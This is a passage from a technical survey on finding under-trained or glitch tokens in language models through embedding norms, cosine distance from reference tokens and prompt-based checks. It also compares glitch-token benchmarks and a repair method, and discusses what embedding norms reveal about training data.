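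Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, checked these bytes in four recent models with separate input and output matrices. In all four models, exactly those thirteen of the byte tokens from 80 to FF had input norms far below those of trained tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tokenized 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages with the tokenizer of Qwen3.8, one of the four models. Three more byte tokens, F1 to F3, never appeared in that text, but their norms were normal. They are legal bytes that begin very rare characters, and they were evidently in the models' training data. A token therefore can't safely be used as a reference token just because it is absent from half a gigabyte of text.

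The same models show how much the norms of unused rows differ between models:

| Model | Reference rows | Their median input norm | Median for ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 243 padding rows | 0.2277 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 243 padding rows | 0.1992 | 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 3 padding rows | 0.0191 | 1.60 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 478 reserved tokens | 0 | 0.81 |

A fixed cutoff at a norm of 0.1 would find unused rows in the last two models and none in the first two, so the procedure ranks tokens within each model. The norm indicator does not strictly need the reference rows in untied models, but they still help by showing what norm an unused token has in that model. In Qwen3.8-27B, the reference rows are very uniform, and 99% of them have norms of at most 0.233.

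Reference rows can also be artificial. Zhang and colleagues report that the input rows of MiniCPM5-2B's reserved tokens had been set to exactly zero, and that all 478 tokens share the same output row, so averaging those output rows gives no more information than using one. Padding rows in E_out need a similar check. If the training software leaves them out of the softmax, they receive no gradient and stay near their starting values, while training changes the row of an ordinary unseen token.

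### How many reference tokens are enough?

One reference token can be enough when the rows of unused tokens are nearly parallel, but often they are not. *To See the Unseen* (2026) measured the cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) between tokens' rows in Gemma 3, whose vocabulary of 262,144 includes 99 tokens that its developers deliberately left unused. In the instruction-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, the average similarity was 0.78 between two unused tokens and 0.09 between two used ones. In the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, it was 0.33, 0.23 and 0.24 for unused tokens and 0.03 or less for used ones.

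So the unused tokens still share a direction in the larger models, but each row also has a large part of its own. Averaging cancels much of that part. If all rows have the same length and any two unused rows have similarity $\rho$, an unused token outside the reference set has this cosine distance from the mean of $n$ reference rows:

$$1 - \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}}$$

| Reference tokens | Distance at $\rho$ = 0.78 (1B) | Distance at $\rho$ = 0.24 (27B) |
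|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 99 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

These scores are calculated from the published averages, not measured. They suggest that one reference token would be enough for the smallest Gemma 3 model, but that the largest needs many. Even with 99 reference tokens, an unused token in the largest model would score about 0.52, far from zero. It would still stand out if ordinary tokens score near 1, the value for perpendicular rows.

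A reference token scores lower than other unused tokens because it is part of the average. With three reference tokens and a similarity of 0.24 between any two unused tokens, each reference token would score 0.30, compared with 0.66 for an unused token outside the set. Low scores for the reference tokens are therefore poor evidence that the indicator works. A fair check is to leave one reference token out of the average and score it against the rest.

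### Planting unused tokens

Researchers who train their own models can put reference tokens into the vocabulary from the start. Chizhov and colleagues reserved three in each of their 100-million-parameter code models. These models tie their embeddings, so the output side of training pushes the row of every token that is not the correct answer. The rows of the reserved tokens must therefore change during training, although Chizhov and colleagues write that they do not. The reserved tokens are still good references, because training pushes the row of any other unseen token in much the same way.

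*MUTANT* compared two tokenizers for Indian languages using a small set of dummy tokens, which were in the vocabularies but never occurred in the training text. Each tokenizer has about 200,000 tokens, and the first 180,000 are the same in both. For the last 20,000, one tokenizer keeps merging parts of words as usual, while the other merges across spaces to form multi-word tokens such as "in the morning". The researchers trained a tied one-billion-parameter model with each tokenizer on about 53 billion tokens. After training, they averaged the rows of the dummy tokens and listed the K tokens nearest to that average by cosine distance, for values of K from 10 to 400. Then they counted how many tokens on each list came from the last 20,000.

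The multi-word tokenizer had far fewer, and its share stayed low as K grew. The researchers show this result as a curve, without a table of counts, and do not report testing any of the tokens with prompts. A list of the K nearest tokens has K entries even if none are under-trained, so the comparison measures which part of the vocabulary those tokens come from. If they were spread evenly, the last 20,000 tokens would supply about 40 of the nearest 400.

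The result is good evidence that these multi-word tokens resemble unused tokens less often than the word fragments they replaced. This is plausible, since a phrase frequent enough to become a token will probably be frequent in the training text too. The result does not show that the multi-word vocabulary has fewer under-trained tokens overall, because the count excludes the 180,000 tokens that the two tokenizers share.

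### Correcting for a direction that all rows share

Cosine distance depends on where the origin is, so adding the same vector to every row of an output matrix can change it. Adding (10, 0) to every row in the worked example turns $u_{\text{ref}}$ into (7.9, 1.9) and the ordinary row (3, 1) into (13, 1). The cosine distance between them drops from 1.49 to 0.013, while the Euclidean distance stays at 5.18. In an untied model, this shift would not change any predictions, but by cosine distance the ordinary token now looks almost like an unused one.

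Land and Bartolo considered two corrections. One subtracts the mean of all rows, $\bar{e}$, from every row before the scoring:

$$e_i' = e_i - \bar{e}$$

This cancels any common shift exactly, whatever its size. The other removes the first principal component, which is the direction along which the rows differ most. If $c$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the correction is:

$$e_i' = e_i - (e_i \cdot c)\,c$$

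After this step, no row has a component along $c$. For example, if $c$ is (1, 0), the row (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). When the shared part of the rows is much larger than their individual parts, a principal component calculated without subtracting the mean lies close to the shared direction, so the two corrections have similar effects.

Unlike subtracting the mean, removing the first principal component can erase the signal that the indicator uses, because the direction along which the rows differ most may be the one that separates unused tokens from used ones. If 1% of the rows lie at a distance $D$ from all the others, they produce a standard deviation of about 0.1$D$ along the line joining the two groups. When ordinary rows vary less than that in every direction, the first principal component lies along this line.

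Land and Bartolo compared plain cosine distance with the two corrected versions on seven models, counting how many of the selected tokens were then confirmed as under-trained by prompting. Neither correction consistently improved the results. Plain cosine distance is the simplest of the three and a reasonable default unless there is evidence that a particular model's rows share a large shift.

### When the indicators fail

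The norm indicator depends on the training recipe, and it can fail if the developers did not apply weight decay to the input embeddings, as in OLMo v1. Anyone who doesn't know the recipe can first check the norms of the padding rows. If these fall in the middle of the distribution, the indicator will not work for that model.

The distance indicators need at least one token that is known to be unused. If no such token is known for an untied model, one can rank the tokens by input norm, confirm some of them with prompts, and use the confirmed ones as references for E_out. For a tied model from an unfamiliar family, one can start with a guess, such as token number 0, rank the vocabulary by distance from it, and read the top of the list. Any obvious placeholders or other tokens there that could not occur in text can then serve as references for a second ranking.

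Including an ordinary token in the reference set by mistake can reverse the ranking. Suppose the set consists of one unused row, (−2.1, 1.9), and one ordinary row, (3, 1). The mean is (0.45, 1.45). The unused token at (−2, 1.9) now scores 0.56 and the ordinary token 0.42, so the ordinary one ranks as more suspicious. With 99 correct references, one mistake would hardly matter, which is another reason to prefer a large set.

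Some tokens appear in training only as inputs, such as the marker that begins a text, which the model never has to predict. Chat training can have the same effect on tokens in the user's messages if the developers compute the loss only on the model's replies. In an untied model, such a token has a well-trained input row, but training has only pushed its output row away from the hidden states. The norm indicator therefore classes the token as normal, while the output-based indicators flag it. Verification will not resolve the conflicting results, because the model has learned not to output the token, no matter how well it reads it.

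In untied models, it is useful to compute both the input embedding norm and the distance in E_out. A normal norm with a low distance suggests that the token was used only as an input. Tied models don't allow this comparison because each token has a single row, which is affected by both its input and output uses.

Changes made after the original training can make all three scores unreliable. *MUTANT* replaced the tokenizer of an existing Llama model, set each new token's row to the average of the rows of the pieces into which the old tokenizer would have split it, and then trained the model further. If a new token never occurs in such further training, its row can still resemble those of ordinary tokens, with a typical norm and a direction far from that of the unused tokens.

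## How closely do these scores track how often a token was seen?

The indicators rank the tokens in a vocabulary, but the ranking reflects how much training each token received only if it matches how often the tokens occurred. Checking this requires a model whose training text is public, so Land and Bartolo used OLMo v1.7 7B, an untied model. For every token, they plotted the input norm and the distances from reference tokens in E_out against the number of times the token appeared in the first epoch (the first pass through the training text).

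All the indicators correlated strongly with the counts across ten orders of magnitude, roughly from one occurrence to ten billion. Land and Bartolo show this in plots but give no correlation coefficient. On a logarithmic axis covering that range, a fivefold difference in count spans only 7% of the axis. The plots are therefore good evidence that the scores separate rare tokens from common ones in this model, but they give little support for estimating a token's count from its score.

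Without the training text, researchers have to estimate token frequency from substitutes. One is a similar public text, which is least reliable for the rarest tokens. Another is the token's number in the vocabulary, since BPE tends to form common tokens first. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports a rank correlation of −0.725 between GPT-2's token numbers and token frequency in a nine-billion-token copy of OpenWebText. (A value of −1 would mean that the two orders are exact opposites.) But a token's number depends on the text used to build the tokenizer, so researchers can't use it to detect a mismatch between that text and the model's training text, which is a common cause of under-trained tokens.

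Token counts can be wrong even when the text is public. OLMo's tokenizer software changed, so running the new version over the old text would miscount some combinations of spaces and line breaks. Land and Bartolo got their token counts from OLMo's developers.

### Estimating exposure without the training text

Most developers keep their training text private. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much training the 256 single-byte tokens in these developers' models had received, because they had converted Qwen3.8-27B into a model that works almost entirely with those tokens. They estimated this in two ways and compared the results.

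Half of these tokens are ASCII bytes, which stand for digits, basic punctuation, unaccented letters and control characters. The other half, 80 to FF in hexadecimal, are called high bytes. They appear only when the tokenizer has no token for a character and encodes it as bytes instead. For example, Qwen3.8 has no token for the rare Chinese character 讷, which UTF-8 stores as the bytes E8, AE and B7.

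The first method was to count tokens in a 540-megabyte sample of public text, which combines web pages, Wikipedia articles, chat logs, code and mathematics. Zhang and colleagues weighted the counts by six guesses at the training mixture. Their base guess was 40% English, 25% Chinese, 15% code, 10% other languages, and 5% each of mathematics and dialogue. With Qwen3.8's tokenizer, high bytes made up 0.207% of all tokens under this guess and between 0.146% and 0.663% under the others. The share was highest when less common languages supplied an extra 10% of the text. High bytes made up 0.003% of the tokens in Russian text but 45% in Amharic, because few Amharic characters have tokens of their own.

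The second route used the norms of the input rows in four models. The rows of padding or reserved tokens served as a baseline for no exposure. To interpret higher norms, Zhang and colleagues built a calibration curve:

1. Take the ordinary tokens, whose frequencies are known from the first route.
2. Group them by frequency and find the median norm of each group.
3. For a byte with norm $n$, find all ordinary tokens with norms within 0.01 of $n$.
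4. Use the median frequency of those tokens as the estimate for the byte.

The two routes are not fully independent because the calibration curve uses frequencies from the first, so a wrong guess about the training mixture would affect both. The comparison with padding and reserved rows avoids this problem because it needs no frequencies.

### The thirteen impossible bytes

The clearest result came from that comparison, which separated the thirteen bytes that cannot occur in valid UTF-8 from all other high bytes. In Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, all thirteen were at the baseline. In Qwen3.8-27B, twelve were below the 99th percentile of the padding rows, and the last, FE, exceeded it by only 0.0002.

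The evidence from MiniCPM5-2B is less clear. Its reserved rows are exactly zero, while the norms of the thirteen bytes range from 0.03 to 0.33, against more than 0.78 for trained tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rows started at normal values and shrank through weight decay without receiving a gradient. However, decay multiplies every unused row by the same factor, so rows that started with similar norms should have ended with similar norms, but the largest is about eleven times the smallest. Different starting values or a few stray updates could explain the spread. The thirteen bytes clearly had very little training in this model, but their norms do not prove that they had none.

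The norms also suggest that some tokens missing from the text sample were seen in training. In Qwen3.8-27B, the missing legal high bytes, F1 to F3, have norms between 0.70 and 0.95, far above those of the padding rows. F1 and F2 can only begin codes to which Unicode has not assigned a character, but Land and Bartolo point out that web pages contain such codes. Eight ASCII control characters are also missing from the sample but have norms typical of trained tokens in three of the four models. In MiniCPM5-2B their norm is 0.51, between those of trained and untrained tokens.

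### How well do the two estimates agree?

The table compares the median frequencies, in occurrences per million tokens, of the high bytes that appeared in the sample. These frequencies were converted from the logarithms that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Model | Estimate from text | Estimate from norms | Norm estimate too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 41 | 36 | 1.1 |
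| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20 | 0.4 | 52 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 93 | 1.5 | 60 |

The close match for MiniMax is partly luck, because the text estimate is uncertain by much more than a factor of 1.1. The share of high bytes in that model's tokens ranges from 0.3% to 3.4%, depending on the assumed mixture.

These are also group medians, which can match even if the norms rank the individual bytes in the wrong order. In Qwen3.8-27B, the norms gave roughly the right frequency for the high bytes as a group but almost no information about which of them were more common, with a rank correlation between norm and frequency of only 0.10.

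### Why one norm can match two frequencies

The errors for Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B are large because token norms in these models rise up to a point and then fall as tokens become more common. A very common token can therefore have the same norm as a much rarer one.

In an invented example, a byte occurs 50 times per million tokens and has a norm of 0.90. Five ordinary tokens have norms between 0.89 and 0.91 and occur 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 40 and 60 times per million. Their median frequency is 0.5, so the estimate for the byte is 100 times too low. Such errors will usually be underestimates, because a vocabulary contains many more rare tokens than common ones.

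Qwen3.5-9B's curve peaks at about 6 occurrences per million. The typical high byte occurs about 20 times per million, so it is past the peak, where the curve is falling. Among that model's high bytes, more frequent bytes tended to have smaller norms, with a rank correlation of −0.65. Qwen3.8-27B has the same vocabulary, but its curve peaks at about 180 per million. Where the curve peaks therefore depends on something other than the tokenizer, and a calibration curve for one model can't be reused for another.

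The fold also affects the most common tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. Under the base mixture, ASCII bytes occur about 90 times as often as high bytes in total, but their median norm is lower, at 1.00 compared with 1.07 for the legal high bytes.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the fold to representation degeneration, the crowding of token vectors into a small region. They suggest that training pulls the most frequent tokens toward the mean direction, which shortens their rows. They did not test this explanation.

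Even on the rising side of the curve, the median norm in Qwen3.8-27B increases by only 42%, from 0.78 to 1.11, while frequency increases by a factor of about 32,000. The norm would grow in proportion to frequency if each occurrence added a fixed amount to a row and weight decay removed a fixed share between occurrences. It grows much more slowly, presumably because updates change direction and become smaller as the model learns the token. On average, a difference of 0.01 in norm corresponds to a factor of 1.4 in frequency, and a difference of 0.07 to a factor of nine. Individual tokens also scatter around the curve, and the rank correlation between norm and frequency across all ordinary tokens is 0.68.

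### Do common tokens have large norms or small ones?

Other papers treat a small norm as a sign that a token is common. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) calls this an established result, citing Liang and colleagues (2021) and Oyama and colleagues (2023). The studies disagree partly because they cover different parts of the curve, different matrices and different models.

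| Model | Matrix | Norm as tokens become more common |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Input | Rises to 1.11, then falls to 1.05 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Input | Rises to 0.96, then falls to 0.79 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | Input | Rises to 0.86, then falls |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | Input | Rises from 1.57 to 1.75, with no visible fold |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Output | No clear relationship |
| OLMo-1B, early in training | Untied input | Nearly all still between 0.8 and 1.0, close to the starting values |
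| OLMo-1B, early in training | Untied output, or tied | Rises up to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls |
| GPT-2 | Tied | Many of the longest rows belong to rare tokens |

Lopardo and colleagues measured the OLMo-1B norms after 20 billion tokens of training. At that stage, the norms of the untied input rows had hardly changed from their starting values, so they carried little information about token frequency. Developers who use input norms during a short test run could therefore miss under-trained tokens.

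Bernas and colleagues compared token frequency with how much each token's input row moved during training, rather than with its norm. They calculated the row's distance from its own average position across a series of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of models that predict the next token, this distance had a correlation of about −0.5 with the logarithm of frequency. In two EuroBERT models, which learn by filling in masked words, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1. The rows of common tokens therefore tended to move less in Pythia and SmolLM2 after the early phase of training.

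That result is compatible with a rising norm, because a row can be long and still move little. The measure could also be misleading for untrained tokens, whose rows would appear even more settled than the row of the most common word. Pythia's developers applied weight decay only to rows used in the batch, so the row of a token that never occurs would not move at all.

Using small norms as a sign of frequency can make a result hard to interpret. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), a study of how text embedding models handle numbers, split number tokens in half by input norm and treated the half with smaller norms as more frequent. The models did not perform consistently better on the numbers assumed to be frequent. Either frequency made little difference or the norms reflected it poorly, and token counts would be needed to tell which.

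How closely output norms track frequency varies by model and by type of token, so the output matrix is not a safe fallback when the input norms fold. Among high bytes, the rank correlation between output norm and frequency was 0.55 in both Qwen models and 0.64 in MiniCPM5-2B, but 0.06 in MiniMax. Across the ordinary tokens of Qwen3.8-27B, it was only 0.03. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the more informative matrix has to be identified separately for each model.

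### What norms can reveal about training data

When a token's input norm falls among those of known unused rows from the same model, and those rows are well separated from the rest, the norm is strong evidence that the token was never seen or had almost no lasting training. On the rising side of a calibration curve, the norm can also indicate the rough order of magnitude of the token's count, but not the count itself. Near or beyond the fold, it shows only that the token received substantial training.

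OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models but not their training text. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the text contained trillions of tokens, with a focus on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, tried to learn more about the text from the norms of the embedding rows. About 936 of the 201,088 tokens formed a separate group with norms near 2. Finke inferred that these tokens had not occurred in training and that weight decay had shrunk their rows.

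A commenter objected that this explanation assumes a particular kind of weight decay and untied embeddings. But the group consists largely of reserved tokens, which supports the inference whatever the mechanism was. The group also includes thirteen single bytes. Eleven are F5 to FF, which cannot occur in valid UTF-8 text. The other two are listed as C4 and BF, which are legal. They seem most likely to be C0 and C1, which are also impossible in valid text, mislabeled through an error in converting token numbers to bytes.

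Finke also proposed using the variance of this group to estimate the variance of the starting weights, and its mean to estimate the number of training steps. These two measurements can't provide both estimates. Suppose an unused row has $d$ values, each drawn at the start with standard deviation $\sigma$, and decay has since multiplied the row by $c$. The norms of such rows then have approximately this mean and standard deviation:

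$$\text{mean} \approx c\,\sigma\sqrt{d}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} \approx \frac{c\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both depend only on the product $c\sigma$. Large starting weights with strong decay can give the same norms as small starting weights with weak decay. To tell these cases apart, one would need to know the initialization or the amount of decay from another source. Even then, the number of steps would depend on the learning-rate schedule.

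Some of the non-English tokens with the highest norms were Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. Finke asked GPT-5 and gpt-oss models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and identify the language of each. GPT-5's weights are not public, but it uses the same basic vocabulary as the gpt-oss models. All the models recognized some of the tokens, which is good evidence that the models' training text included those phrases. Finke concluded that many of the others were unlikely to have been in the training data.

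The norms suggest otherwise. If decay shrank unused rows to a norm of about 2, a row with a much higher norm must have received updates, so its token probably did occur in gpt-oss's training text. A model might still fail to translate a phrase it had seen only in lists of spam terms. Finke found such lists on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the number of search results there had a rank correlation of 0.448 with the number of correct answers. This is consistent with GitHub being a source of training text, but phrases common on GitHub may also be common elsewhere on the web.

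The English tokens with the highest norms were either very common or typical of reasoning about code. Finke suggested that reinforcement learning on coding tasks might have been the last stage of training, or that reasoning tokens receive unusually large updates. It is impossible to tell from the norms which explanation is right, because they combine the effects of the original training and everything done afterwards. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* also looks for traces of training data in gpt-oss, but uses directions in the output matrix instead of norms.

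## How is a suspected token confirmed by prompting?

The indicators rank tokens by how under-trained they appear, but a low score does not prove that a token causes problems. Land and Bartolo therefore prompt the model to output each candidate, using prompts that work for almost any normal token, and measure the probability the model assigns to the candidate.

### Three prompts and a 1% rule

Each of their three prompts contains the suspected token and makes it a natural continuation:

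- a series of trials in which the output always equals the input
- a question about what a string means, which people usually answer by quoting the string
- a string repeated over and over, as if without end

Each prompt sets up a text for the model to continue, as in the 2023 test of GPT-2 and GPT-J. The prompts therefore work on base models, which are trained only to continue text, as well as on models with instruction training.

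The model generates three tokens after each prompt. Land and Bartolo look up the candidate's probability at each of these positions and keep the highest value over all prompts:

$$c(i) = \max_{q}\,\max_{k}\; p_{q,k}(i)$$

Here $p_{q,k}(i)$ is the probability of token $i$ at position $k$ after prompt $q$. The token counts as confirmed under-trained if $c(i)$ is below 1%. Checking three positions allows for a model that starts its response with a space or a quotation mark.

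In the invented example below, each entry is already the highest of the three positions.

| Token | Trials | Question | Repetition | Maximum | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " cat" | 96% | 71% | 99% | 99% | No |
| " practition" | 0.3% | 0.1% | 4% | 4% | No |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.04% | Yes |

The rule is strict: it confirms only tokens that the model almost never produces, and leaves many unreliable ones unconfirmed. For example, " practition" is not confirmed, even though the model gives it a probability of at most 4% when it is the right token, and so will nearly always write something else.

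A confirmed token may have failed because its input row is too uninformative for the model to identify the token, or because its output row is too far from the hidden states for the model to write it. The prompts require both reading and writing the token, so they don't distinguish between these causes.

### What does the 2% cutoff miss?

Land and Bartolo normally test only the 2% of tokens with the lowest indicator scores. To see what this misses, they ran the prompts on the whole testable vocabulary of OLMo v1.7.

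| Tokens tested | Number | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 2% by indicator | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| All | 49,575 | 191 | 0.39% |

Testing the other 48,582 tokens confirmed only 16 more, or about one in 3,000. Testing only the 2% of tokens selected by the cutoff therefore found 92% of all the confirmed tokens. A random 2% of the vocabulary would have contained about four of them.

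The 16 extra tokens may not be under-trained. If one in 3,000 well-trained tokens failed the prompts for some unrelated reason, about 16 of the 48,582 would fail. Counting the 16 tokens in OLMo's public training text could show which are rare.

The main table in Land and Bartolo's paper gives 178 confirmed tokens for the same model, not 175. The choice of indicator changes which tokens they test, so their counts for this model range from 175 with the input norm to 179.

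This check covers only one model, where most of the tested candidates passed. The cutoff can miss more under-trained tokens when nearly all candidates fail, as they do in the code models that use ordinary BPE.

### Errors in both directions

Some tokens fail the prompts even though they appeared many times in training. The clearest case is a control token that appears in training only as an input, such as the marker that begins a text. Land and Bartolo also found models that translated a word instead of copying it. If a model responds to the German word " Hinweis" with "note", the low probability of " Hinweis" comes from the model's tendency to translate, not from the token's rarity in training.

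Spaces cause a similar error. A vocabulary often has separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and a model may output the version without it. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 98% to "karp" and 0.5% to " karp". A person would accept "karp" as a correct copy, but the rule confirms " karp" as under-trained. Checking the model's output can help identify these cases, since the same word without its space suggests a false alarm, while an unrelated word such as "distribute" does not.

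Other tokens pass the test but still cause mistakes. The prompts contain the string several times, and the model only has to copy it. A model might do that and still misread the token when it occurs once in a long document. So Land and Bartolo's counts are better read as counts of severe cases than of all tokens that could cause an error.

A fixed cutoff also affects models differently. Land and Bartolo found that Jamba, which combines attention with a running state, concentrates probability on unusually few tokens. Suppose a model gives 91% to one token and 9% to the candidate. Their logits differ by ln(0.91/0.09), or about 2.3. If another model's logits were all twice as large, the difference would be 4.6 and the candidate's probability would be 0.97%. A 1% cutoff would count the candidate as under-trained in the second model but not in the first, although both models rank the two tokens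 in the same order.

### Models without published weights

The standard test needs the probability of a particular token, which companies that run closed models often do not provide. Land and Bartolo therefore adapted the test for chat models. They gave the model a Python list of strings, asked it to print the list in another format, and checked whether the strings were unchanged in the output. This task requires the model to copy each string exactly instead of commenting on it, and the quotation marks show where each string begins and ends.

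This method revealed strings that Mistral, Claude and OpenAI models of 2024 could not reproduce. The problem was therefore not limited to open models, but these results don't give a reliable rate. Without the weights, it is impossible to compute an indicator for ranking the vocabulary, so candidates have to come from a published tokenizer or from open models by the same developer.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* covered the whole vocabularies of some OpenAI models in the same year. GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated " davidjl" as "justice", and GPT-4 turned "NoArgsConstructor" into "NoSuchElementException". The two models share a tokenizer, and 1,827 tokens failed in both. This overlap of about 65% is nearly double that between the two Llama 2 models.

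Newer models have replaced all of these. *GlitchPatch* cites later reports of glitches in GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6, but the GPT-6 report is a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop, which may not involve an under-trained token.

Testing a new model with old strings can be misleading. The tool garak, which probes language models for weaknesses, includes a test that asks a model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and other strings from 2023. A tokenizer without single tokens for these strings splits them into ordinary pieces, so a model that repeats them all may still have under-trained tokens of its own.

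### Repetition, spelling and length

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* introduced a wider definition based on three tasks. Given the string "Hello", the model has to repeat it, spell it as "H-e-l-l-o" and give its length as 5. Each prompt includes worked examples and begins the answer for the model, to discourage refusals.

The paper gives a token one point for each task it passes and defines the glitch score as minus the total. A token that passes all three tasks scores −3, and one that fails a single task scores −2. The threshold is −2, so a token that fails even one task counts as a glitch token. By this definition, the seven models tested had 7,895 glitch tokens.

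Many of these failures are weak evidence that a token is under-trained. Text-davinci-003 did not repeat the ordinary word "Assuming" and instead answered as if it were the start of a sentence. Vicuna-13B shortened the German word "Werke" to "Werk". GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word, which also counted as a failure, although the paper's definition excludes safety objections. Strings made up entirely of punctuation and other non-letter characters accounted for 80% of the repetition failures in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72% in GPT-4.

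The paper's frequency counts are stronger evidence of this. On average across the seven models, glitch tokens made up between 2.1% and 3.4% of all tokens in three datasets of instructions and conversations. Tokens this common in ordinary chat text cannot all have been rare in training. For example, Vicuna-13B spelled the glitch token "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n".

*GlitchPatch* applies the three tasks to ten open models, using a set of tests called GlitchQuiz, which Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, had developed. It tests every entry in each vocabulary and classes between 11.9% and 19.5% of them as glitch tokens. The paper also recounts them under two narrower definitions:

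| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 16,579 | 22,026 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 | 13,488 | 15,878 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 35,152 | 48,287 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 | 23,706 | 29,451 |
| Mistral 7B | 3,058 | 4,400 | 6,240 |
| All ten models | 146,079 | 207,604 | 265,098 |

Using repetition alone cuts the total by 45%. Between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens in each model fail only the length task.

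The two Llama models show that the number of glitch tokens depends on the model's ability as well as on the tokens. They share a vocabulary, but the larger model has 28% fewer glitch tokens, and the number that fail only the length task drops from 5,447 to 2,390. A model that spells and counts better passes more of the tests, even if both models saw each token equally often in training.

*GlitchPatch* argues that failures on the length task are mostly specific to particular tokens, because at least 80% of the tokens in every vocabulary pass it. But long strings are harder to count than short ones, so a model that is poor at counting would also fail on some tokens and pass on others.

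### Why the totals differ so much

Even when tested only on repetition, the ten models in *GlitchPatch* fail on 6.8% to 9.6% of their vocabularies, while Land and Bartolo's full test confirmed 0.39% of OLMo's testable tokens as under-trained. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap, but the tests also measure different things.

| Test | A token counts if | What has to come back |
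|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Its probability stays below 1% after all three prompts | The same token |
| *GlitchMiner* | It is not the top choice after any of three prompts | The same token |
| *GlitchPatch*, repetition only | The answer to one prompt is wrong | The same string |
| *GlitchPatch*, full definition | The answer to any of three tasks is wrong | The right string, spelling or number |

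*GlitchMiner* requires a token to fail with all three prompts because a single repetition prompt is sensitive to wording and can produce false positives. Its rule is still broader than Land and Bartolo's. A token that is the second most likely output for every prompt, with a probability of 30%, counts as a glitch token for *GlitchMiner* but is far above Land and Bartolo's 1% limit.

Neither of the first two tests is a stricter version of the string tests. A model that copies a string by spelling it out from shorter tokens passes a string test, but Land and Bartolo's rule could still confirm the single token for that string as under-trained. A token with a probability of 4% would pass their test but normally fail the string test.

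The results also depend on which tokens are tested. Land and Bartolo leave out unreachable tokens and tokens that contain only part of a character. *GlitchMiner* excludes these and special tokens, while *GlitchPatch* includes every vocabulary entry. If a token's bytes do not form valid text, the model has to list them one by one and count them, which is hard even for a byte it has seen often.

The *GlitchPatch* experiments show how much the result depends on whether a test requires one failure or many. Before trying to repair a token, the procedure tests the model with twelve further questions about the token's string, four for each task. In Qwen3.8-27B, only about 0.1% of the glitch tokens failed all twelve and were set aside. Two of the questions have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get at least one of them right about three times in four, which is not often enough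 to explain such a low figure. Most of these tokens cause errors on some of the questions but not all of them.

### Does the token cause the failure, or the string?

A model may fail on a string because its token is under-trained or because the string is hard to copy, spell or count. To distinguish these causes, a tester can give the model the same string split into different tokens. If the model then succeeds, the original token was at least part of the problem.

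*GlitchPatch* does this to repair glitch tokens. For each one, it looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same bytes, tests up to eight of them with prompts, and stores the best. When the glitch token later appears in a user's text, the software replaces its ID with the stored sequence, without changing the tokenizer.

A simpler approach would be to delete the merge that creates the token, but longer words may depend on that merge. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token and "Infrastructure" is a normal one built from it. Deleting the merge splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails on it. Deleting the merges for all glitch tokens in this model repaired 41% of them but broke 6.5% of the normal tokens, so the total number of glitch tokens rose.

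Replacing only the glitch tokens avoids this damage. On average, the chosen sequences repaired 85% of the tokens by the three-task definition and 82% of those that failed repetition. This is good evidence that the single token, and not only the string, contributes to most failures. A sequence could pass by luck when several are tried, but *GlitchPatch* uses different prompts for the final test. In Qwen3.8-27B, it stored a replacement for 89.2% of the glitch tokens and 87.5% passed the final test, so luck explains little of the result.

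The type of split matters too. In three of the models, replacing each token with the two pieces that BPE had merged to form it repaired only 38% to 44%. The pieces of an under-trained token can be poorly trained themselves, and an unusual split can make a string harder for a model to process even when each piece is common. A successful repair thus shows that the replacement presents the string better than the original token did, but not how often the token occurred in training.

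Replacing glitch tokens has a larger effect when a task needs the exact string. In four standard benchmarks, 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token. *GlitchPatch* replaced at least one token in 489 cases across the ten models, which corrected five wrong answers and made two right answers wrong. The effect was much larger on tasks that researchers built around the strings, which involved answering a question about a named entity, copying a sentence exactly or using the string as a name in program code. On these tasks, replacing the tokens raised average accuracy over five models from 45.2% to 67.8%.

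## What has been found across open model families, and what caused it?

Land and Bartolo ran their verification prompts on many open models in 2024. Among the ten models below, the number of confirmed under-trained tokens ranges from 14 in Pythia to 3,161 in Gemma 2B.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed | Tested | Share of tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 | 999 | 6.7% |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 | 999 | 20.0% |
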